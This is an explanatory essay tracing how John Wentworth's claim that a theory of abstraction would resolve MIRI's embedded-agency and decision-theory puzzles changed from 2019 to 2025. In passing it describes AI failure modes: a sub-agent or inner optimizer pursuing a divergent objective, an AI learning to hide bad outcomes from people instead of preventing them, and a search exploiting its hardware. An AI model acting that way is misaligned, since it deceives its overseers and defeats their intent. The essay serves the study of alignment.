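# Would a theory of abstraction solve the decision-theory problems of AI alignment?

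## Background: embedded agents, puzzles of choice, and abstraction

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend. One theoretical branch studies how an agent, meaning any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, should reason and choose when it is part of the world it acts on. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California, did much of this work in the 2010s. Its researchers drew up a list of puzzles about choice, self-knowledge and trust that existing theory could not handle.

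Since 2019 John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has argued that the field should start instead by explaining abstraction, or how a small model can leave out most of the world and still predict it. He expects most of MIRI's puzzles to then become easy, disappear, or prove unimportant.

### Agents outside the world and inside it

The textbook theory of rational choice places the agent outside its world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), MIRI's main survey of the subject, illustrates such an agent with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He affects the game only through button presses and observes it only through pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. Since the game does not contain him, he never has to think about himself. Choosing well is then a well-defined mathematical problem, written arg max f(a),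 which is to find the action a with the highest payoff f(a).

The most complete formal version of Alexei is AIXI, a model by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that might be generating its observations and weights a program of length ℓ by 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward under this weighted mixture. No computer can run AIXI, which must be larger and more powerful than any world it reasons about.

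Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, an embedded agent. She is part of the world she models and tries to change, and she is smaller than that world. She has no fixed input and output channels, she can reason about and alter herself, and she is made of the same stuff as everything around her. Their survey sorts the resulting problems into four areas, though they warn that the four are heavily entangled.

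Most of the famous puzzles come from decision theory. Emmy has no function f to maximize. Her choice is itself a fact about the environment, and she will only ever make one choice. To compare her options, she needs counterfactuals, which describe what would happen if she took an action, including one she will not take. The usual way to calculate them is with conditional probability, P(B|A) = P(A and B)/P(A). But if Emmy knows herself well enough to be certain that she will not do A, then P(A) is zero and the formula gives 0/0.

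Emmy also cannot hold a complete model of the world, because it would have to include a complete model of her own head, which cannot fit inside that head. Standard Bayesian learning starts from a list of possible worlds and removes the ones that conflict with observation, but Emmy's list does not include the true world. Even if she knew the laws of physics exactly, she could not work out most of their consequences. Researchers use the term "logical uncertainty" for uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but has not worked out. Emmy therefore has to think in terms of objects such as tables and chairs, and move between that level and finer ones when needed. Self-reference is another problem. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the final route of an unfinished road while the construction crew reads the map and deliberately builds a different route, so no map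 can be accurate.

Robust delegation is the problem Emmy faces when she learns, rewrites herself, or builds a successor. She wants the result to be more capable than she is while keeping her goals and standards, and she must trust it without being able to predict what it will do. People who build a machine smarter than themselves face the same problem. Researchers say that an agent "tiles" when its copies and successors keep its goals and standards. Agents that rely on formal proof face the Löbian obstacle, which is that they cannot in general prove that a successor using the same proof system is trustworthy. Robust delegation also includes corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by its operators.

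The last area, subsystem alignment, is about conflict inside the agent. An agent that wants to save the world may set up a sub-agent to raise money, and the sub-agent may propose plans that raise money but wreck the world. Conflict can also arise by accident, when a search through a rich enough space of programs returns one that is itself an optimizer, with an objective that merely overlapped with the intended one during the search.

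### The puzzles of choice

The five-and-ten problem is the simplest of these puzzles. An agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Demski and Garrabrant describe a reasonable-looking design that takes the five. The agent has access to its own source code and the code of its small world. It searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds a proof with x larger than y, it takes the five. Otherwise, it takes the ten.

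The trouble comes from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. For any statement P, if a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then the system can prove P. Let P be "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0". Suppose there is a proof of P. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the five. It receives $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true because the agent does not take the ten, and in formal logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of P would make P true. The agent can prove this itself, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. It then takes the five because of a belief that is technically true.

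Adding a little uncertainty often doesn't help. An agent that almost always turns left may conclude that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and so expect disaster if it turns right. Forcing the agent to try each action at random now and then works better, but Demski and Garrabrant give a counterexample. An agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. If the agent steals only as a rare random experiment, it may go unpunished, since the interviewer cannot foresee the theft. The agent therefore doesn't learn from its experiments that it would lose the job if it stole habitually.

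Newcomb's problem is older and comes from philosophy. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind. She has already gone, and the agent must decide whether to take both boxes or only the opaque one. If the 99% applies to whichever choice the agent makes, those who take only the opaque box average $990,000 and those who take both average $11,000. Yet whatever the opaque box now contains, taking both yields $1,000 more.

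In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, two agents running the same program must each cooperate or defect, without communicating. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The two agents will make the same choice.

In counterfactual mugging, a more extreme puzzle, a perfect predictor called Omega tosses a coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails. Before the toss, a disposition to pay was worth $4,950 on average (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), but now it is worth minus $100. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) rules out two easy reasons to pay. The agent hears of the game only after the toss, so it could not have committed to paying in advance, and it will never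 meet Omega again.

Demski and Garrabrant describe a more ordinary case with the same structure, a card game. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she holds a low card, she loses nothing by showing it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that she has a high card whenever she doesn't show it, and she then loses a dollar. Always showing low cards costs her 50 cents on average, while never showing them costs 25 cents. To keep her card secret when it is low, she must give weight to what she would lose if it were high.

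The rival decision theories differ in the question an agent asks before acting:

- Under evidential decision theory: which act would be the best news to hear I had taken?
- Under causal decision theory: which act of mine causes the best outcome?
- Under functional decision theory: which output of this decision procedure, wherever the procedure runs, leads to the best outcome?
- Under updateless decision theory: which policy, covering every observation I might make, would have looked best before I observed anything?

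On Newcomb's problem, the evidential and functional agents take one box and the causal agent takes both. Evidential reasoning goes wrong in a different problem, where a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent who enjoys smoking abstains because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion, even though abstaining would not prevent cancer. A functional agent smokes because the lesion, unlike Newcomb's predictor, does not model anyone's decision. In counterfactual mugging, causal and evidential agents refuse to pay and an updateless agent pays, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*.

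Philosophers disagree about whether the newer theories are improvements. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares, defends taking both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem where both are transparent. It grants that most two-boxers leave with $1,000 and most one-boxers with $1 million, but denies that this makes one-boxing rational.

The newer theories were also unfinished. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, reported that no one had a satisfactory account of what would follow if a fixed algorithm returned something other than its actual output. They also could not say in general how an agent would recognize its own algorithm in another machine, perhaps in a different programming language. Updateless reasoning has a further gap, which Demski and Garrabrant trace to world-models. It requires an earlier self who could foresee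 every situation, but an embedded agent keeps running into possibilities it had never thought of.

### Why MIRI cared

MIRI's interest in these puzzles began with a worry about testing. Soares and Fallenstein argue that good behaviour under test cannot justify high confidence in a system smarter than its makers, because the system will meet situations that nobody imagined. They recall a genetic algorithm that was supposed to evolve an oscillating circuit but instead turned the tracks on its motherboard into a radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. To trust a system in unforeseen conditions, its designers need to know why its decision method leads to good decisions, and that requires a definition of a good decision. Causal and evidential decision theory go wrong on small, fully specified problems, so neither supplies that definition.

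So the puzzles served mainly as symptoms of confusion about good reasoning. Demski and Garrabrant say they study agents who know their own actions because the confusion appears even when everything about the world is known and the task is to pick the larger pile of money, not because they fear that future machines will have this problem. Humans take the $10 without difficulty, which suggests that human decision-making involves something the formal models lack. MIRI's staff compared the situation to probability theory. Trial and error can produce a good reasoner under uncertainty, as evolution produced humans, but an engineer who works that way cannot predict which designs will be safe or find the root cause when one fails.

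The choice of rule also mattered to MIRI. Soares and Fallenstein show that a capable system that starts with causal decision theory would only partly correct it, because it would judge each change by the theory it already has. A causal agent that is about to be copied will rewrite itself to cooperate with the copy, because the rewrite causes both to cooperate. It will not do the same for predictions based on its older code. In their example, a researcher has the agent's original source code and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. The agent has a chance beforehand to rewrite itself so that it never pays, and a researcher who foresaw this would not release the virus. But the causal agent reasons that the prediction depends on its old code, which nothing it does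 now can affect, so it declines the rewrite and pays.

Researchers have always disagreed about how much this work reduces the danger from real AI systems. Rice and Manheim (2022), who give four arguments for the work, call it "one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches" to AI safety.

### Abstraction

High-level models, the tables and chairs, are one item among many on the embedded-agency list. Wentworth moved that item to the centre.

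An abstraction is a summary that throws away most information about a system yet still answers some class of questions about it reliably. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, each with a position and a velocity, but one can calculate its pressure very accurately from just the temperature, the number of molecules and the volume. A street map of New York leaves out potholes, water mains and the width of the pavement. One can use it to find the distance from Times Square to the Metropolitan Museum, but not to decide where to dig. Whether a summary is good therefore depends on the questions, and even a good one is rarely exact. For example, a computer chip treats 0.01 volts and 0.02 volts alike as a logical zero, and very occasionally noise in the wires makes the result wrong.

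Wentworth's mathematics relies on conditional independence. Two quantities are independent if learning one does not change the probabilities of the other. They are conditionally independent given a third quantity if this is true when the third is already known.

Suppose a room is equally likely to be hot or cold and has a sensor at each end. Each sensor reads "high" with probability 0.9 if the room is hot and 0.1 if it is cold, and their errors are independent. Before either sensor is read, the probability that the second reads "high" is 0.5. Both read "high" with probability 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41, so after seeing "high" on the first, the probability for the second rises to 0.41/0.5 = 0.82. The readings are therefore far from independent. But if we already know that the room is hot, the second sensor reads "high" with probability 0.9 whatever the first one reads. If A and B are the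 readings and T is the state of the room, hot or cold, then T screens off A and B from each other, meaning that P(A, B | T) = P(A | T) × P(B | T).

In a valid abstraction, the low-level details of a system's parts are unrelated once one knows the high-level summary. Once the temperature and the rest of the summary are known, the exact motion of the molecules at one end of a container gives no further clue to the exact motion at the other end, because countless collisions in between have scrambled everything else. This criterion also exposes bad summaries. If a summary included the size of the room but not its temperature, one sensor's reading would still help to predict the other's, which suggests that the summary is missing something the two ends share.

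In an interview for the podcast AXRP, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth applied the idea to agents. The laws of physics include no boundary between an agent and its environment. Biologists say that the bacterium *E. coli* gathers information about sugar and swims towards it, but their working models contain only chemical reactions and feedback loops, not goals or beliefs. On Wentworth's account, the agent is an abstraction, a compressed description of the chemistry, and the boundary between agent and environment is part of that description. The textbook picture of Alexei and his game would then be a summary of something more like Emmy, and a theory of abstraction should specify when that summary is valid.

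Wentworth also proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which he described to Filan, the podcast's host, in three parts. First, many different kinds of minds, if evolution or training shaped them in our physical world, will converge on roughly the same abstractions. Second, these are mostly the abstractions that humans use. Third, they consist mostly of information that stays relevant at a distance, since noise wipes out nearly all the detail about any small piece of the world before it can affect things far away. If the hypothesis is right, researchers should be able to find recognizable concepts inside an AI system built quite differently from a brain. That matters for alignment because people value high-level things, such as trees, windows and other people, and care hardly at all about fluctuations in quantum fields.

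His favourite evidence is how children learn words. An image of a million bits can take 2^1,000,000 forms, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible ways to sort images into apples and non-apples. A learner with no prior preference among them would need an impossible number of examples, but a baby needs only one or two. This shows that babies start with strong expectations about which groupings are worth naming. It is weaker evidence that the expectations come from the structure of the world, since all babies have human brains. Wentworth also pointed out that good performance alone does not force the convergence, because a system could encrypt everything on the way in, decrypt it on the way out, and behave perfectly with nothing legible in between. He expects the additional pressure towards convergence to come from selection for strategies that still work when conditions change a little.

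At the time of the AXRP interview, Wentworth had theorems about which information survives over long distances, but his mathematics did not yet cover which minds would converge. His later work with David Lorell centres on natural latents, which are variables that screen off the parts of a system from one another and can be read off from any of several parts. An overview page, *Natural abstractions*, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on such questions.

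## What the research plans claim, and how the claim changed from 2019 to 2025

Wentworth made the strongest version of the claim in *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019), a response to Demski and Garrabrant's survey. He wrote that the problems of embedded agents "mostly reduce to problems of abstraction", and that once researchers solve abstraction, solutions to the rest "will probably just drop out naturally". He said he was explaining an intuition, not proving it. He ended the post with the weaker claim that abstraction is not the whole problem but covers enough of the difficulty to lie "on the critical path".

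Since 2021 he has also published his research plans every December. These plans are the best record of how the claim changed.

### The claim in 2019

Wentworth took the four areas of the survey in turn, and he asked much more of abstraction in some than in others.

The claim fits world-models best, because Emmy's model must be smaller than the world and is therefore an abstraction of it. Wentworth listed six problems for a theory of abstraction to solve, including how to tell which questions one can answer with a given map, how to build the most compressed map that is enough to answer a given set of questions, and how to use several maps together consistently. He thought this work would directly address several items on the embedded-agency list, such as what happens to an agent's goals when it replaces the world-model in which they were expressed.

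Maps that affect what they describe are harder. If enough drivers follow a traffic app to a quiet road, the road fills up. Wentworth suggested that the app might do better to choose randomly among a few routes, but judging that requires a standard for what makes a map good when the map itself changes the traffic. He expected a theory of ordinary maps to supply that standard, though in the post's summary he only hoped it would.

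Wentworth asked for less on decision theory. An agent that compares its options needs a causal map, which represents what affects what. The question "what would happen if I did A?" must have the same meaning on the map as in the world, and the agent must be able to find its own computations on the map. An agent needs all of this to pose a decision problem, but could have it and still lack a rule for choosing. Wentworth left open how an agent should treat copies of itself, as in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. He allowed that some answers might lead to higher payoffs than others, but said researchers could work that out later, using a theory of abstraction.

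Wentworth called self-modification "hard mode". The agent must model its whole process of making maps, predict what would happen if it changed that process, and check that goals it stated in terms of the old map still make sense on the new one. He put these questions on a second level, for researchers to attempt once they had a theory of abstraction that covered maps containing themselves.

He also named some problems of self-modification that "don't inherently involve abstraction", though he guessed that they were usually easier. These include how an agent could make its code run faster without changing its behaviour, and how it could modify its own decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein's example of the researcher with the virus involves the second problem. The agent ends up paying because causal decision theory gives it no reason to rewrite itself. So even in 2019, Wentworth's claim did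 not cover one of MIRI's main reasons for studying decision theory.

To handle conflict inside an agent, the theory also has to be computable and include algorithms for recognizing agents, and the maps they make, inside a larger system. Wentworth thought alignment would require solving this recognition problem anyway, because an AI meant to serve human values must first be able to identify the humans.

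### Four claims of different strength

These passages, together with later ones, contain four claims that are easy to run together. The differences show up when one applies each claim to a single puzzle, such as how an agent can build successors that keep its goals:

- **Abstraction is a prerequisite.** Researchers cannot properly solve the puzzle until they understand abstraction, and it may still be hard afterwards.
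- **Abstraction makes the puzzle easier.** Some work remains, but much less than if researchers attacked the puzzle directly.
- **The solution drops out.** A finished theory of abstraction already contains the answer, or very nearly.
- **The puzzle never becomes a technical problem.** Nobody who builds or analyses AI systems will need the answer, with or without a theory of abstraction.

Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for the next. For example, understanding Fermat's Last Theorem requires arithmetic, but knowing arithmetic does not make the theorem easy to prove.

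The prerequisite claim has by far the most support in the texts. In 2019 Wentworth called abstraction "a prerequisite to new decision theories" and denied that abstraction depends on new decision theories. In *The Plan* (2021), the first of the yearly accounts, he called abstraction a "bottleneck", a term he has used ever since. Removing a bottleneck lets work proceed but does not finish it. He went further in a comment under the same post, writing that solving any of the problems MIRI has worked on requires progress on the general theory of agency, for which abstraction is the main foundation. He would distrust a solution to tiling made without such progress and expect it to run into trouble in practice.

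The clearest passage claiming that abstraction makes the puzzles easier is in the same comment thread, in an exchange between Wentworth and Garrabrant. Wentworth expected that reflection, an agent's reasoning about itself and its successors, would become "way easier to analyze" after researchers had worked out the parts of the theory of agency that do not involve it. He acknowledged that the impossibility results in logic give an outsider good reason to expect the opposite. In December 2022 he reported that his prediction was coming true in his own work, and that nearly everything else in the theory of agents had become much easier once he had a workable definition of abstraction. This was his own impression, and he did not support it with a solved puzzle from MIRI's list.

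The claim that solutions would follow from a theory of abstraction rests on the opening of *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, where Wentworth qualified it with "mostly" and "probably". He did not repeat it in any of the yearly plans. He came closest in *The Plan* (2023), where he wrote that about 80% of the tiling problem seems to lie in saying accurately what makes one thing a copy of another. He also guessed that 60–80% of philosophy consists of finding precise definitions for intuitive concepts. Both figures are informal, and nothing in the plans shows that the rest of the work is easier.

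The claim that some puzzles never become technical problems has the least support. It comes from a parenthetical remark in another 2021 comment under *The Plan*. Garrabrant had suggested that MIRI wanted a prescriptive theory of how agents ought to reason, while Wentworth wanted a descriptive theory of how actual agents work. Wentworth replied that people who start from prescriptive principles tend to miss basic questions, such as what a goal or an optimizer is, and that he had seen no sign that starting from description misses anything comparable. He added that he knew of philosophical arguments to the contrary, linked to one, and said he did not expect such things to "cash out into any significant technical problem". He compared them to arguments about solipsism, the doctrine that only one's own mind exists.

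So Wentworth was dismissing arguments that a descriptive theory of agents would leave out some key principle. He did not mention Newcomb's problem, the five-and-ten problem or counterfactual mugging, though a reader could extend his remark to them, since they all ask what an agent ought to do. The remark cannot cover every puzzle about reflection, because in the same thread Wentworth agreed that reflection is an important bottleneck for the theory of agency and expected it to be central to how an AI might rapidly improve itself.

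It therefore overstates Wentworth's view to say that he thinks abstraction would dissolve the puzzles. Philosophers dissolve a puzzle by showing that it rests on a confusion and needs no answer. Wentworth often says that the field is "fundamentally confused" about agency, which invites this reading, but he explained in 2021 that he meant researchers do not know which questions to ask, which approximations work, what they can safely ignore, or how to divide the problem into parts. Curing that confusion would leave them with a well-posed problem still to solve. Wentworth does not dissolve any of the famous puzzles of choice in the 2019 post or in the plans.

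### From learning human values to choosing a target

In 2021, *The Plan* proposed that researchers first sort out their confusions about agency, then build an AI that correctly learns human values and optimizes for them, which Wentworth called ambitious value learning. To sort out the confusions, he planned to start with abstraction and then move to what he called selection theorems, which would explain why training and evolution tend to produce systems with certain features, such as separable modules or goal-directed behaviour. He expected selection theorems to resolve most of the remaining confusions.

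Decision theory appears in this plan mainly as an example of MIRI asking slightly wrong questions. MIRI had studied agents that choose by searching for proofs, like the one that takes the $5 bill. Wentworth objected that nobody who wanted to understand how *E. coli* makes decisions would start with such agents. His own list included only one piece of ordinary decision theory, repairing the theorems that justify maximizing expected utility, which he described as cleaning up.

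MIRI had posed the tiling problem as a question about one proof system proving things about its successor. Wentworth saw it instead as a baseline model of evolution. The model would begin with agents that copy themselves exactly, then add small copying errors and compare the results with real organisms. This version avoids the Löbian obstacle because organisms such as bacteria don't have to prove anything about their descendants, but it also leaves out MIRI's original question of how an agent can justifiably trust a successor more capable than itself.

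The plan also lists seven basic questions that Wentworth thought nobody yet knew how to frame. They include whether *E. coli* is an agent and whether it has a model of the world, what kind of thing human values are, and whether a given neural network contains smaller agents and what they want. All seven are about finding agents in a physical system or identifying their goals, not about how an agent should choose when someone has predicted its choice or how it should reason about its own reasoning. By the end of 2021, the emphasis had moved away from the decision-theory puzzles.

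In December 2022 Wentworth changed the second step. Until then he had mostly ignored corrigibility. The properties researchers wanted from a corrigible AI seemed to him to have no single idea behind them, and MIRI had found that its attempts to define corrigibility formally were incompatible with maximizing expected utility. He also thought value learning would provide some corrigibility anyway, because people want an AI they can correct.

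Wentworth reversed this last argument after a conversation with Yudkowsky. If people value corrigibility, then an AI that learns their values has to represent corrigibility too, so whatever makes it hard to express mathematically is also an obstacle to value learning. Wentworth went back to MIRI's negative results and found them less discouraging than he had assumed. He also found an older argument of Yudkowsky's that corrigibility might be a natural concept. The argument starts with an AI that may make mistakes while building a second AI, and so has reason to want the second one to accept correction. This is the problem of robust delegation again, used here as a clue to how corrigibility could be defined.

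Wentworth concluded that corrigibility was one of several candidate targets for early advanced systems. Others included human values, doing what the user means, and imitating humans. He thought the choice should depend on which of these can be expressed naturally in the AI's internal concepts, which he regarded as largely an empirical question. Learning human values remained his long-term aim. His daily research stayed the same, because he expected to need a theory of abstraction whatever the target.

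In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, Wentworth rebuilt the steps around this idea. Researchers would learn enough about agency and abstraction to do interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained AI, in a way that stays reliable for new systems. They would then look through the AI's concepts for a good target and "retarget the search", which means finding the part of the AI that searches for ways to achieve a goal and replacing that goal with the chosen concept. Wentworth presented this as a typical path to success among many possible ones. He said he worked on robust bottlenecks, the subproblems on which many different plans get stuck.

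Decision theory has a smaller role in these steps than in MIRI's plan. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a definition of a good decision so that designers could know in advance why a system's decision method would work. Under Wentworth's revised plan, designers take the decision-making machinery that training produced and replace its goal. Neither step requires them to settle the dispute between causal and functional decision theory. But if the trained machinery chose badly in situations where those theories disagree, a better goal would not fix it.

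### What would come after a theory of abstraction

By 2023 Wentworth had a clearer idea of the result he hoped for, a "grand theorem" about systems under selection pressure, such as training or evolution. The theorem would show that certain structures inside these systems tend to match the natural abstractions in their environment. Researchers would then know which parts of a network to treat as its concepts and what those concepts refer to.

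*The Plan* gives three examples to explain why embedded agency depends on a theory of abstraction. One is that it is hard to define a copy. Another is that people care about actual trees, even though "tree" is a variable in their own models of the world. The last is that concepts survive when an agent changes its basic picture of physics. Wentworth admitted that this example was "kind of a cheap shot", since it is so obviously about abstraction. All three examples concern what a concept refers to rather than how an agent should choose.

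The grand theorem would not have finished the job even for tiling. Wentworth expected it to identify which structures many different minds would recognize as a thing, and probably which they would recognize as copies of a thing. Researchers could check the answers by looking inside trained networks. They would then be able to define a tiling agent and detect one, but would still have to work out which agents tile and under what conditions. Accordingly, he put tiling on a list of subproblems to address after the theorem:

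- **Embedded tiling agents**, followed by agents that copy themselves imperfectly and so evolve.
- **Thermodynamic arguments about agents**, which would treat optimization under uncertainty somewhat as physicists treat heat engines.
- **Corrigibility**.
- **Reductive semantics**, Wentworth's name for a theory of how words get their meaning from patterns in the physical world.

Tiling and corrigibility have their own places on this list, which suggests that Wentworth no longer expected their solutions to follow automatically from a theory of abstraction. The order was not new, since he had already put self-modification on a second level in 2019, but he now described the remaining work as separate projects.

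Decision theory is not on the list, so four years after calling abstraction a prerequisite to new decision theories, Wentworth had no stated plan to develop one. He said the list was not comprehensive, however, so the omission does not show that he considered the subject finished or unimportant.

Some of the work didn't have to wait for the theorem. Wentworth thought that solving the full problem of corrigibility probably required an understanding of abstraction, but that other people could already look for a kind of goal that avoids MIRI's impossibility results. At the end of 2024, he left the plan's steps unchanged and reported that he and Lorell had done some early work on semantics, corrigibility and thermodynamics, but he mentioned none on tiling.

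*The Plan* (2025) repeats the same steps, and Wentworth now calls natural abstraction "the most robust bottleneck" for plans that are not doomed for other reasons. The problems he lists next are all about abstraction itself. Some concern the physical world. He asks why technical diagrams, from electronic circuits to dependency graphs, nearly all have the same form, and what the natural way is to represent the information in a good summary. He also asks how high-level laws, such as those for gases and circuits, follow from low-level ones, and how to efficiently generate a realistic low-level state from a high-level description. The main remaining problem concerns minds, and is how structure in the environment comes to be represented inside a trained network.

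That update mentions embedded agency only in a sentence recalling the 2023 arguments, and it does not mention tiling, corrigibility or decision theory. Wentworth refers readers to the 2023 version for the full plan, so he had not withdrawn those later projects. He and Lorell were still looking for a way to make further progress on abstraction, and they did not yet have the grand theorem that was supposed to come before the later projects.

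## The case for studying abstraction first

Wentworth's argument starts from the fact that an embedded agent's memory is part of the world, so it is too small to hold a full record of the world. Suppose the memory has n bits and the rest of the world has m bits. The memory can sort the 2^m possible states of the rest of the world into at most 2^n groups, so each group contains on average at least 2^(m−n) states that the agent cannot tell apart. If m is only 100 larger than n, that is about 10^30 states. A Bayesian learner needs even more memory, because it has to keep track of every world that might be the real one.

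According to *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, an embedded agent can model its whole world exactly only if that world is so repetitive that a short description captures it. The streets of New York are not that repetitive at the level of atoms, so an agent in a world like ours has to throw information away. Abstraction means doing this while keeping enough information to answer some questions reliably, which the agent must do to succeed at anything.

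This is close to a proof as a claim about agents, but it doesn't follow that researchers must understand abstraction in general before they can understand agents. Filan made this objection on AXRP, remarking that nobody needs the philosophy of language to study agents, even though "agent" is a word. Wentworth accepted that Filan might be right. Physicists pinned down force, mass and pressure without a theory of concepts, and agency could turn out to be more like those than like "water bottle" or "sunglasses". But Wentworth answered that researchers who study agency directly are making slow progress. Claude Shannon, whom he considers the kind of genius who appears once in fifty or a hundred years, took ten years to work out the four or five main concepts of information theory. Wentworth wants a faster method, and he said that his work on abstraction was already helping him to understand agency.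 The case for studying abstraction first therefore rests partly on a bet that it will be faster.

### Choosing and self-improvement

An agent that maximizes expected utility calculates E[u(x)], the average payoff u over the possible outcomes x, weighted by the probabilities in its map. To compare two actions, it has to use the map to work out what would happen under each. A map can predict well and still get this wrong. For example, a map might record only that storms tend to follow low barometer readings. It would forecast the weather quite well, but an agent that used it to choose actions might try to prevent a storm by forcing the needle up.

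This is why Wentworth asks for a causal map on which the agent can find itself. If it can't, the map is little help in deciding what to do.

This step shows that an agent needs abstractions that preserve causes as well as correlations. But Wentworth requires the world itself to be causal, so that there are facts about what would have happened, which the map can match. Decision theorists dispute this assumption. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers and two-boxers can agree about everything that has happened and about how good the predictor is, but disagree about whether to hold the contents of the opaque box fixed when imagining a different choice. A more accurate map doesn't settle this, because they disagree about which imagined changes an accurate map should support.

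The last step concerns an agent that improves itself and, in doing so, replaces the map it used to state its goals. If the new map has no entry for something the agent wanted, or has three entries where the old map had one, the agent needs a way to translate its goals. Any self-improving agent whose goals refer to its own concepts faces this problem, no matter how good its decision rule is.

Translation is only part of self-improvement. Wentworth's 2019 post sets aside the questions that are not inherently about abstraction, such as how an agent could change its own decision theory. He thought people should work on these too, and that they were more open to gradual progress than questions about maps that contain themselves. He also guessed that they were usually easier, but the Löbian obstacle is a reason to doubt this. An agent could translate its goals perfectly into its successor's concepts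 and still be unable to prove that the successor is trustworthy.

### Copies, trees and new physics

The 2023 edition of *The Plan* illustrates the argument with three problems. For tiling, Wentworth starts with a bacterium. He wants a function that he could run on a low-level simulation of physics to find out whether, and where, anything in it reliably copies itself. When a bacterium divides, neither daughter cell matches the parent atom for atom, so a definition that required exact copies would exclude bacteria, while one that accepted a rough resemblance would include a spreading fire. Wentworth asks for a definition that agrees with intuition, tolerates small differences, and lets researchers derive general properties of self-copying things to check that the definition is right.

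This explains why he estimates that about 80% of the tiling problem is defining what makes one thing a copy of another. The estimate is plausible for bacteria, where almost all the difficulty is in defining "thing" and "copy". It doesn't apply well to MIRI's version of the problem, where researchers specify the successor's proof system exactly. They already know whether it is the same as the original's, but the Löbian obstacle remains. Abstraction matters again when the successor has a different model of the world, because someone then has to define what it means for the two agents to have the same goals.

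The pointers problem is the most developed of the three. Wentworth set it out in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), where he called it the main conceptual barrier to alignment at the time. A person who plants a tree wants the actual tree to be healthy, not just to believe that it is. But "the tree" is a latent variable in the person's model of the world, meaning something the person infers from observations, such as the light reaching their eyes, and never observes directly.

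Two facts about human values seem to conflict. People's values cannot be about complete low-level states of the world, because people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. Yet people care about how the world is, including parts they will never see, such as the happiness of strangers. So the inputs to their values are high-level concepts in their heads, but they want the things those concepts represent to be in good condition in the world. Some of those things may not exist, as in Wentworth's example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts.

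An AI that ignores the problem can go badly wrong. Suppose it shows people pictures from various possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some of these worlds a genocide is taking place, but people notice it only when the pictures include news coverage of mass graves. The AI may conclude that people want to keep genocides out of the news. It would then have learned to make people think things are going well instead of making things go well.

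Having the AI describe its possible actions and asking people to rank those instead doesn't solve the problem, because people cannot work out all the effects of an action and their models of the world contain errors. Some actions may not fit into their models at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern thinker's. Watching how people behave doesn't solve the problem either. Their behaviour depends only on what they believe about the tree, and it reveals nothing about how much they value things their choices cannot affect.

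If the AI adopts the human's model of the world, it inherits the human's mistakes, but if it uses its own better model, the things the human values may not appear in it. To avoid both problems, the AI needs to know which of the human's concepts correspond to something in the world, and what they correspond to. Wentworth thinks this is possible for many concepts. Even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree gives information about others, so "tree" refers to a pattern that does not depend on the human mind.

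Of the three problems, the pointers problem best supports the claim that abstraction is necessary. Without some account of the correspondence, it is unclear what it would mean for an AI to learn human values. But to keep the example simple, Wentworth states the problem for an agent that stands outside its world, like Alexei, and uses ordinary causal decision theory. The problem therefore arises without any of the puzzles about embedded choice, and solving it could leave all of them unsolved. In a later discussion, Wentworth listed corrigibility and some problems of decision theory as separate from it. A solution also wouldn't determine what to do for the person who cares about ghosts. It could show that the concept refers to nothing, but whether that person should then care about something else is a question about values.

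An ontological crisis happens when an agent replaces its basic picture of the world and its goals refer to things in the old picture. The history of heat shows why this need not be a disaster. Many eighteenth-century chemists thought that heat was a fluid, and physicists now explain it as the motion of molecules. Someone who wanted a warm room could change theories without changing goals, because a warm room is the same thing under both theories. Wentworth expects natural abstractions in general to survive such changes. If a tree is defined by the information that its parts share and that trees have in common, then the definition doesn't refer to atoms or fields, so a new theory of matter doesn't change it.

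If he is right, a theory of abstraction would solve most of this problem, which consists almost entirely of matching concepts across two models. The exceptions are goals that refer to something found only in the old model. For example, a person who wanted to own as much of the heat fluid as possible would face a real crisis, because the new model has no such fluid.

### Bacteria, markets and proofs

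Wentworth also argues that MIRI chose the wrong agents to study. In his account, its researchers began with properties they wanted an AI to have, such as stable goals under self-modification, and only secondarily tried to understand agents in general. That led them to agents that reason by formal proof. It also seems possible to describe bacteria, cats, markets, companies and neural networks in terms of wants and beliefs, so Wentworth wants one theory that covers them all. In the 2021 edition of *The Plan*, he argues that a general theory should be easier to find, because biology, economics and machine learning supply plenty of data, and more useful, because it is more likely to apply to AI systems that nobody has designed yet. He added that his criticism applied to some MIRI researchers much more than others, and Garrabrant disputed his account of MIRI's aims.

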